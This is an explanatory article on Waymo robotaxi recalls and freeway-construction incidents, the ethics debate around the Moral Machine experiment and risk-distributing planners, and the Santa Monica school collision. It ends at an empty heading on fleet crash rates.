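On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Traffic Technology Today calls both collisions minor but dates them to 2022.

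Waymo explained in February 2024 that its software had predicted the wrong path for the pickup because the tow truck and the pickup kept pointing in different directions. A vehicle's orientation usually shows where it will go next, since cars cannot move sideways, but a towed vehicle goes wherever the truck pulls it. Uber's program made a similar error in Tempe when it predicted that Elaine Herzberg's bicycle would follow the traffic lane.

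The next recall began in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. An empty Waymo on its way to a passenger was pulling over at low speed when it hit a wooden utility pole. The pole stood level with the road surface, with no kerb around it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the form that Waymo filed, such a collision could happen only if four things were true at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
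- The perception system had given the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

The form does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs some estimate of this kind so that it doesn't brake for a drifting leaf as it would for a concrete block. Waymo left the section on the cause blank. One possible cause is that the software had seldom had to judge a pole in the roadway, because poles almost always stand behind a kerb.

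### How a planner can choose to hit a pole

A planner commonly gives each possible path a cost and picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose that the cost is

cost = 100 × p × s + r

where p is the probability of touching an object, s is the object's damage score, from 0 for a leaf to 1 for a wall, and r covers everything else, such as delay, discomfort and blocking the road.

The car in the alley has three choices. It can pull over at the nearest spot, which means driving into the pole (p = 1, r = 2). It can steer around the pole and stop farther on (p = 0, r = 6), or it can stop where it is and block the alley (p = 0, r = 10). The numbers are invented, and Waymo's real planner is surely more complicated.

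| | Pull over into the pole | Steer around it | Block the alley | Cheapest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct damage score, 0.9 | 92 | 6 | 10 | Steer around it |
| Damage score too low, 0.02 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Hit the pole |
| Score too low, but the map shows a hard road edge (adds 50) | 54 | 6 | 10 | Steer around it |
| Score too low, but a bin with a score of 0.3 stands beside the pole (adds 30) | 34 | 6 | 10 | Steer around it |

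The program has the pole's position right in every row. It drives into the pole in the second row because one number, the score, is wrong, and any score below 0.04 would have the same result. The last two rows show why Waymo's list has four conditions. A correct map, or a bin in the right place, would have prevented the crash, and the bad score would have gone unnoticed.

Waymo corrected both the software and the map, and every car had both updates 16 days after the crash. The map repair is more limited because it protects a car only from poles that Waymo has mapped, not from poles put up later. Waymo's description of the repair also implies that the map did not meet the company's own specifications, which called for a hard edge near poles. When a planner relies on a map in this way, a drafting mistake can have the same effect as a perception failure. A map error also helped set the Cruise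 car moving in San Francisco.

A planner that has learned from examples may contain no explicit formula, but it still has to trade one risk against another. Engineers can't fix it by correcting one number.

### Gates, chains and floodwater

In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because an older version of their software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The company knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. It had replaced the software by the end of 2024.

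A chain across a driveway is hard for lidar to detect. Laser beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a thin chain can hang between two of them. A gate is much too big to fit between the beams, so at least some of these cars probably detected the barrier and misjudged it, as the car in the alley did with the pole.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. Slowing down is the right response to a large puddle, but it does not stop a car from losing control in deep water.

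Waymo's interim remedy was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places likely to flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company also had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions had not covered enough.

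### School buses and the fix that may not have worked

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has swung out its stop arm, a small stop sign on the side of the bus. The rule exists partly because the bus hides children about to walk out in front of it.

Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped for school buses, but some then drove on while the stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The software sometimes determined that the waiting car was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

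The feature already existed, but it began to cause trouble only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. That improvement turned a harmless courtesy in another part of the program into a traffic offence. Engineers who tested the two parts separately could easily have missed the problem.

The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated every car so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. When it filed the recall in December, Waymo had linked the error to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

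Waymo argued in its filing that the cars' sensors still worked fully while the cars were passing the buses, so they could detect and avoid children. That lowers the risk, but no sensor on the car can detect a child through a bus. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations. In one, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

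In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said every car had the update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB has been separately investigating the cars' behaviour around school buses since earlier in the year.

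The update did not end the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while some nine months of school passed between the update and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 3.

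One explanation is that the update corrected one error and left others. The recall covered cars that had slowed or stopped for a bus and then set off again. In its original information request to Waymo, NHTSA defined the problem more broadly, and included passing a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm. A rule about when to set off again would not help a car that fails to stop in the first place. The 25 violations that the two school districts recorded are also about twice the number of citations that Waymo linked to the error.

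In reply to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". If so, later updates may have fixed what the first one did not. But a citation requires a witness or a camera, and an official who decides to issue one. The first incident on Waymo's list led to no citation. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. The share of encounters with stopped buses in which a Waymo drove past would settle whether the later updates worked, and Waymo's cars record the data needed to calculate it.

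### The police officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Once the intersection appeared clear, the Waymo drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* gives this account from Waymo's filing for recall 26E087.

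A crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA in May, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same collision. It happened in Austin while the Waymo was moving at 8 mph. An officer, perhaps the same one, had directed the other car into the intersection. Both cars were towed, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo wrote that its car had stopped and then set off after the cross traffic cleared, but did not mention an officer telling it to stop.

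A person who sees an officer disappear behind a truck knows that the officer is still there. A driving program accounts for the hidden officer only if its designers or its training made it do so. The tracker can keep an object on its list after the sensors lose it, but someone has to decide for how long. A truck 20 metres long, crossing at 5 metres per second, hides a person standing behind it for about four seconds. If the tracker dropped unseen people after two seconds, it would drop the officer before the truck had passed.

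The car has to remember the officer's instruction as well as keep the officer on the list. "Stop" stays in force until the officer gives another signal, even if the car loses sight of the officer. But officers also finish their work and leave, and a car that never dropped an instruction could then wait at an empty intersection indefinitely. It needs a way to end the wait, such as asking a remote worker to look through its cameras.

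The other vehicle was also hidden, but the Waymo may never have detected it before, so the program could not rely on memory. A cautious program allows for a car coming out from behind any large obstacle at normal speed. A car doing 30 mph that appears 15 metres away arrives in 1.1 seconds. The Waymo, at 8 mph, could stop within about 2 metres, but that doesn't help if its front end is already in the other car's path. According to the Austin report, the Waymo slowed down to yield, and the cars collided anyway. It would have been safer to stay behind the line, as the officer had ordered.

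Waymo began sending an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It had fixed the pole error in about two weeks. TecnoAndroid says the recall was late partly because Waymo and NHTSA were discussing how the cars should handle hand signals.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. The answer isn't obvious, because a car that obeys anyone is easy to misdirect, but one that obeys only people in uniform will ignore a bystander who is keeping traffic away from a crash.

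### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. The trouble there has lasted through most of 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
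| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars |
| 25 June | Waymo began to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the spring incidents. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone. At other times it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, and so steered the car into the closed lane.

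The second cause is the same problem as with the utility pole, but at higher speed. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 20 points to following a swerving truck and 15 to entering a coned-off lane. The car will drive through the cones. If the engineers raise the penalty for the closed lane to 60, the car will stay behind the truck. But no fixed penalty is right every time. When the car ahead has crashed and there is no room to stop, a closed lane may be the best escape if it is empty and the worst if people are working in it.

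A car that detects obstacles by the space they fill can also miss a lane closure marked with cones. Where the speed limit is 65 mph, US guidance lets road crews place cones along a closed lane up to 130 feet (40 metres) apart. A map of occupied space would show a few small objects with gaps wide enough to drive through. To stay out of the lane, the software has to treat the cones as a line. Once the car is through, the lane ahead is empty, and nothing would make it slow down unless the software recognises the closure. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a San Francisco construction zone in May, told CBS News that the car sped up as they passed signs and lights, with police in the distance.

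Waymo's June update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Slowing down may be the most useful change, because it works even when detection is uncertain. Under hard braking, a car needs about 17 metres to stop from 35 mph, compared with 60 metres from 65 mph. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, which should help where crews have announced the work, but not where they have just arrived at a crash. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bay Area passengers had to wait longer than others for freeway rides, which were not due to resume until around the end of July.

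All eleven incidents in the autumn came after this update. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction zone on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, for instance so that a crew can clear debris. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Human drivers who have never met a traffic break tend to slow down and stay behind the flashing lights, but the Waymo drove as if the patrol cars were slow vehicles to overtake.

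Waymo had also adjusted where its cars could drive, to make them less likely to enter closed lanes. The three incidents on 9 November came three days after that change, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*. The article also reports that Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, believes Waymo has struggled with details such as the gap between two cones since it moved to end-to-end AI, which can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. His theory is plausible, but Waymo moved onto freeways only in late 2025, so the new setting could account for much of the trouble however the software is designed.

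The incidents also came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably get it right, but every Waymo with the same software is likely to make the same mistake there until someone at the company notices and stops the cars. On a freeway there is little time to intervene, because a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres in the ten seconds that a remote worker might need to understand the scene.

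### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV told CBS News that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective measures that followed the May incidents.

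Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries. It reports none for any of the eleven autumn incidents and says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both points are relevant to the cars' overall safety, but eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence that a twelfth would be harmless. Road workers stand a few metres from traffic and rely on drivers to stay out of the closed lane.

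Waymo then halted freeway service in its other markets too. It had also been using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 19 November, Waymo filed the closed-lane recall, 26E086, which covers its fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

At the end of November, Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed-lane error. Its robotaxis continue to carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

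## The Moral Machine experiment and rules on whom a car may endanger

A Waymo car hit a utility pole because its software had given the pole a low damage score. A planner that compares collisions by how much harm they would do needs a similar score for people. If every path open to a car might kill someone, its engineers have to decide beforehand how it will choose, and a rule to always brake and stay in its lane is one such decision.

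### The trolley problem and cars that sacrifice their passengers

The question resembles the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes a version in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless an observer flips a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of flipping the switch, but far fewer approve of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, although that also kills one person to save five. Foot and Thomson wanted to explain why the two cases seem so different, not to find a rule for vehicles.

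Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put car versions of the problem to about 1,900 Americans in six online surveys. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one pedestrian.

Participants were much less keen to own such a car. One survey asked them to imagine riding with a family member and to rate, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy each type. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different programs. They gave the program that would sacrifice the car's passengers a median of 50 points when rating programs for other people's cars, but 33 when rating which to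 buy themselves.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person does best by riding in a self-protective car while everyone else rides in a self-sacrificing one. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, but most participants opposed that. Participants' median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 to 21 when the government required it to minimise casualties.

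A rule that put buyers off could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and a self-sacrifice rule would prevent another 50. Delaying the cars by two days would then allow about as many deaths as the rule prevents in a year. This assumes the cars are much safer than human drivers.

The participants earned 25 cents each for answering questions about cars that nobody could yet buy, so the exact figures mean little. Robotaxis have also changed the situation, because a Waymo passenger buys a ride and the company chooses the planning software, though it too may worry about losing customers.

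### What the Moral Machine found

In June 2016 the same three researchers and several others launched the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge dilemmas of this kind. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. In a typical one, a car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer.

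The Moral Machine website varied nine factors: species, number of people, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. It combined them at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each factor by averaging over the others.

Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing elderly ones. Users had to spare one group or the other, so this means they chose the young about three times in four. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

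The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants into three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and participants there had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consisted of Latin America, France and some places with French influence, and participants there had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and people of high status. Participants from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Those from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between rich and poor characters.

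The sample was very large but self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who choose to play an online game about car crashes and people who don't. The game also showed users exactly who would die and what kind of people they were.

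### Whether people want cars to weigh age or status

Another problem is that the game gave users no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to test whether this mattered. One group had to choose between, for example, a car that saves women and one that saves men. The other group could also choose a car that treats both equally.

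In the group without that third option, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the group that had it chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. One could describe the same car as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study, where the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status.

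Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who set a slider for each factor, whose midpoint meant equal treatment. Most users still favoured young people, larger groups and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common setting was equal treatment. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have discouraged some users from moving it all the way to the midpoint.

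The two teams therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Both found strong support for saving more people, and neither found good evidence that people want cars to favour women, the fit or the rich when equal treatment is an option. They still disagree about age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally.

### Whether real cars face such dilemmas

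Many philosophers and engineers think these scenarios are a poor guide to real crashes. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* explains two of the main objections, which the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made in 2016. In trolley cases the outcome of each choice is certain, but a car's designers can't be sure what a manoeuvre will do. Trolley cases also leave out whether the person who chooses will be morally or legally responsible, which matters a great deal to a car company.

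In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich doubts that such cases will arise often, because the car would have to have too little control to avoid a collision but enough to determine whom it hits. He thinks questions about ordinary situations deserve more attention, such as how fast a car should approach a crosswalk when its view is limited.

The crashes in Tempe, Tongling and San Francisco support these objections. There is no record that the software in any of them chose between two people. Uber's software failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path, and Cruise's failed to detect that a woman was under the car.

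*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* goes further, arguing from vehicle dynamics that a car facing any such dilemma should simply make its best emergency stop.

This advice in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* makes physical sense, because braking and turning both use the tyres' limited grip. A car that swerves as hard as it can has no grip left for braking.

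As a rough calculation, if a car's tyres can accelerate it at 7 metres per second squared in any direction, moving two metres sideways takes at least 0.76 seconds.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move two metres sideways | Impact speed if the car brakes for an obstacle at the swerving distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 13 metres | 10 metres | 14 mph |
| 65 mph | 60 metres | 22 metres | 52 mph |

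At 30 mph, swerving helps only if the obstacle is between 10 and 13 metres away. Even then, braking is clearly better if somebody is standing in the other lane, because the car would otherwise hit that person at 30 mph instead of hitting the first one at 14 mph or less.

At 65 mph, a car can steer around many obstacles that it can't stop for. A pedestrian hit at either 52 or 65 mph would probably die, so braking doesn't settle whether the car should hit five people or one. Such a case must be very rare, but the argument for simply braking works much better in cities than on highways. Philosophers still dispute how useful the comparison with trolleys is, and Nyholm (2023) returns to the question in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

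### How a planner distributes risk

Even if a car never faces a trolley problem, its planning software distributes risk on every trip. A car that leaves a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic. The engineers who set that distance decide how to divide the danger between the cyclist and the people in the cars, whether or not they think of it as an ethical question.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a planner that makes this division explicit. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user nearby:

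R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision, based on predictions of where the others will go. H is the harm, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst. The harm depends largely on how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. If road user A collides with road user B, and their masses are m_A and m_B, the change in A's speed is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × their relative speed

When a 1,920 kg car travelling at 30 mph hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 28.8 mph and the car's by 1.2 mph. A planner designed to protect only the car's passengers would therefore give little weight to avoiding that collision.

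The planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk if a safer one exists. For example, it might stay behind a cyclist when overtaking is too dangerous. The limit can't be zero, because then the car would never move. The planner then compares the remaining paths by comfort, progress and risk. Its risk score combines the average risk to everyone, how unequally the risk falls, the worst harm anyone could suffer, and who is responsible for the danger.

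These principles can conflict. Suppose a car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist when another car, with only a driver inside, comes round a bend. The first car can move close to the cyclist or stay further out. The figures below are invented, and the probabilities and risks are in millionths.

| | Close to the cyclist | Further out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
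| Risk to the passenger | 0 | 50 × 0.8 = 40 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 50 × 0.8 = 40 |
| Total risk | 60 | 86 |
| Highest risk to one person | 60 | 40 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A planner that minimises total risk drives close to the cyclist. The argument for this is that it leads to the least harm over many such encounters. A planner that protects the person at greatest risk leaves the cyclist more room, on the grounds that the cyclist should not bear all the danger to keep two people in cars entirely safe.

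Geisslinger and colleagues understand protecting the worst-off differently. Their planner measures the worst possible harm, however unlikely, and by that measure the car should stay close to the cyclist. Because this measure ignores probability, they reduce its influence by raising the harm to a power. If average risk, inequality and worst harm have equal weight, the car in the example stays further from the cyclist only when that power is above about 52, so a technical setting that few people would notice determines who bears the risk.

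Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own car. The highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under their planner, while the highest risks to its own car were about the same. In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under both planners, perhaps because there were few crashes to compare. The experiment shows that engineers can shift risk deliberately, but the researchers leave the question of how to set the weights to public debate.

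The most contentious part of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is how it treats responsibility. It gives less weight to the risk to people who cause the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules, though it never ignores them completely. It might have given less weight to the risk to Elaine Herzberg, who crossed away from a crosswalk, and to the woman in San Francisco who crossed against the signal. Many Moral Machine users would approve, but a minor traffic offence does not seem a good reason to expose somebody to a greater risk of death. A program also can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge.

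*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that planners have usually treated risk as potential harm to the automated car. It proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all the road users involved and minimise the risk from each perspective.

### Germany's rules

Germany was the first country to draw up official guidelines on these choices. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had fourteen members, including lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. One of its 20 rules prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Another puts human life above animals and property.

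The commission was less clear about whether the number of victims should matter. It prohibited "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several, following a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. But it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reasoned that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, much like vaccination. The members could not agree on what a car should do when it can save only some of several people already in immediate danger.

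Parliament adopted part of this in a law on driverless cars that came into force on 28 July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). The current text of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Road Traffic Act, 1909) requires such cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

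The law doesn't include the commission's ban on offsetting victims. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit comparing numbers of victims. A 2022 decree adds that a car must not put its occupants' protection above that of other people. These rules don't determine which path the car should take in the cyclist example, because neither path depends on anyone's age or sex, and a planner could choose either while counting every person's risk equally.

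The ban on weighing age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine experiment, and Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash if a car sacrifices children. The ban fits Bigman and Gray's results much better. It need not stop a car from recognising children, who move less predictably than adults. A planner can slow the car because a child may run into the road, without treating the child's life as worth more.

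### Whether a machine may make a lethal choice

Some people object to any such rule, even a fair one. The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies." The commission gives the example of a car on a hillside road coming upon children playing. A human driver could choose to drive over the cliff or risk killing the children. In a driverless car, a programmer has already made that choice without knowing the situation, and the person inside no longer decides whether to give up their own life.

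This argument is about the driver's freedom, but the children have no say in either case. A passenger in an ordinary taxi also has no say. It is therefore a better argument against forcing people to give up driving than against robotaxis.

A broader objection is that a program has no moral agency. It doesn't understand what death is, and it can't act out of concern for anyone or regret what it has done. The commission concluded that software cannot replace the judgment of a responsible driver. Bigman and Gray cite research suggesting that many people would rather machines did not make important ethical decisions.

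As Geisslinger and colleagues point out, however, drivers in an emergency mostly act on instinct, and many crashes are over before a person could think about whom to spare. The realistic alternative to a programmed rule is therefore a reflex. Critics can answer that a company that programs a car to hit one person instead of five has planned a death, whereas nobody plans a reflex. This is a serious objection to a rule that picks out victims, but it has less force against a planner that gives cyclists more room, since such a planner aims at nobody's death and every way of driving leaves some risk.

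Another worry is that nobody will be held responsible for the choice. A court can judge a driver afterwards and take fear and haste into account. The commission notes that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A program can be neither punished nor excused, so the commission says accountability passes to the manufacturers, the operators and the authorities that approve the cars. In principle this is sound, because those people had far more time to think than any driver. Whether they are held accountable in practice depends on liability law and on who is charged. In the Tempe case, the operator pleaded guilty, although she had not designed the software.

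A setting that undervalues cyclists also endangers them wherever the software runs, so it can put far more people at risk than one driver's bad habit. But engineers can correct a setting across a whole fleet, as Waymo did after the pole collision, much faster than anyone could change millions of drivers' habits. Outsiders can't object to a setting they don't know about. The commission wanted guidance on programming to be public and open to review by an independent body, which would make a choice programmed in advance easier to defend than a driver's reflex.

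Its comparison with vaccination offers a further defence, but only for rules that reduce everyone's risk. Suppose a rule cuts pedestrian deaths from ten a year to six but raises passenger deaths from two to three. It saves three lives overall, and someone who both walks and rides may well be safer. Someone who always rides is worse off, so the rule can't be justified to them as being in their own interest. One has to argue instead that passengers should accept some extra danger because their cars endanger people on foot.

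## Waymo's safety record compared with human drivers

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl crossing the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed. Critics replied that a careful driver would have been going more slowly in the first place. Waymo also says that its fleet as a whole injures far fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance.

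### The Santa Monica collision

The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit her. The impact was near the car's right headlight, and she was coming from the left, so she had almost got past.

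The car stopped at once. A remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, by contrast, had started to pull over by itself with a woman underneath it.

Waymo calculated that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It described its model as peer-reviewed but did not name it. The description fits NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. NIEON estimates when such a driver would react, then simulates the driver's braking and steering. The response time varies with the situation, and Waymo's researchers fitted it to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

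*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, in 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%. NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The sample was small, and all four researchers worked for Waymo.

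NIEON covers only the emergency. Scanlon and colleagues explain that the model driver behaves exactly as the Waymo car did before the conflict, including travelling at the same speed. The Santa Monica comparison therefore assumed a human who was also driving past the school at 17 mph.

Waymo's own figures show how much that assumption matters. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, and 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking distance would have stopped it from √253, or about 16 mph. At 15 mph, braking from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. The model human slowed from 17 to 14 mph, and 17² − 14² = 93, so an attentive human could have stopped from √93, or about 10 mph, and perhaps from somewhat more, since a slower car covers less ground while the driver reacts.

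The safety engineer Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have adapted before the girl came into view. Children, a crossing guard and stopped cars were all signs that somebody might run out. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should release the video so people can see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

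The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before. At 17 mph, it would have left the slower zone about 1.6 seconds before the collision. However, it had just turned a corner and may still have been gaining speed when it left that zone.

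Waymo is probably right that its car braked sooner than a person would have, but the critics make the stronger case on whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced another model, ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a danger and avoids the conflict, so it could provide the comparison that Koopman wants.

Two federal agencies are investigating the collision. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, on 28 January to examine whether the car used appropriate caution, whether it obeyed speed limits around schools and how it behaved after the impact (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The Straits Times reported no outcome when it mentioned this evaluation in November. The NTSB published its preliminary facts in March and has not yet determined a probable cause.

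### Crash rates across the fleet

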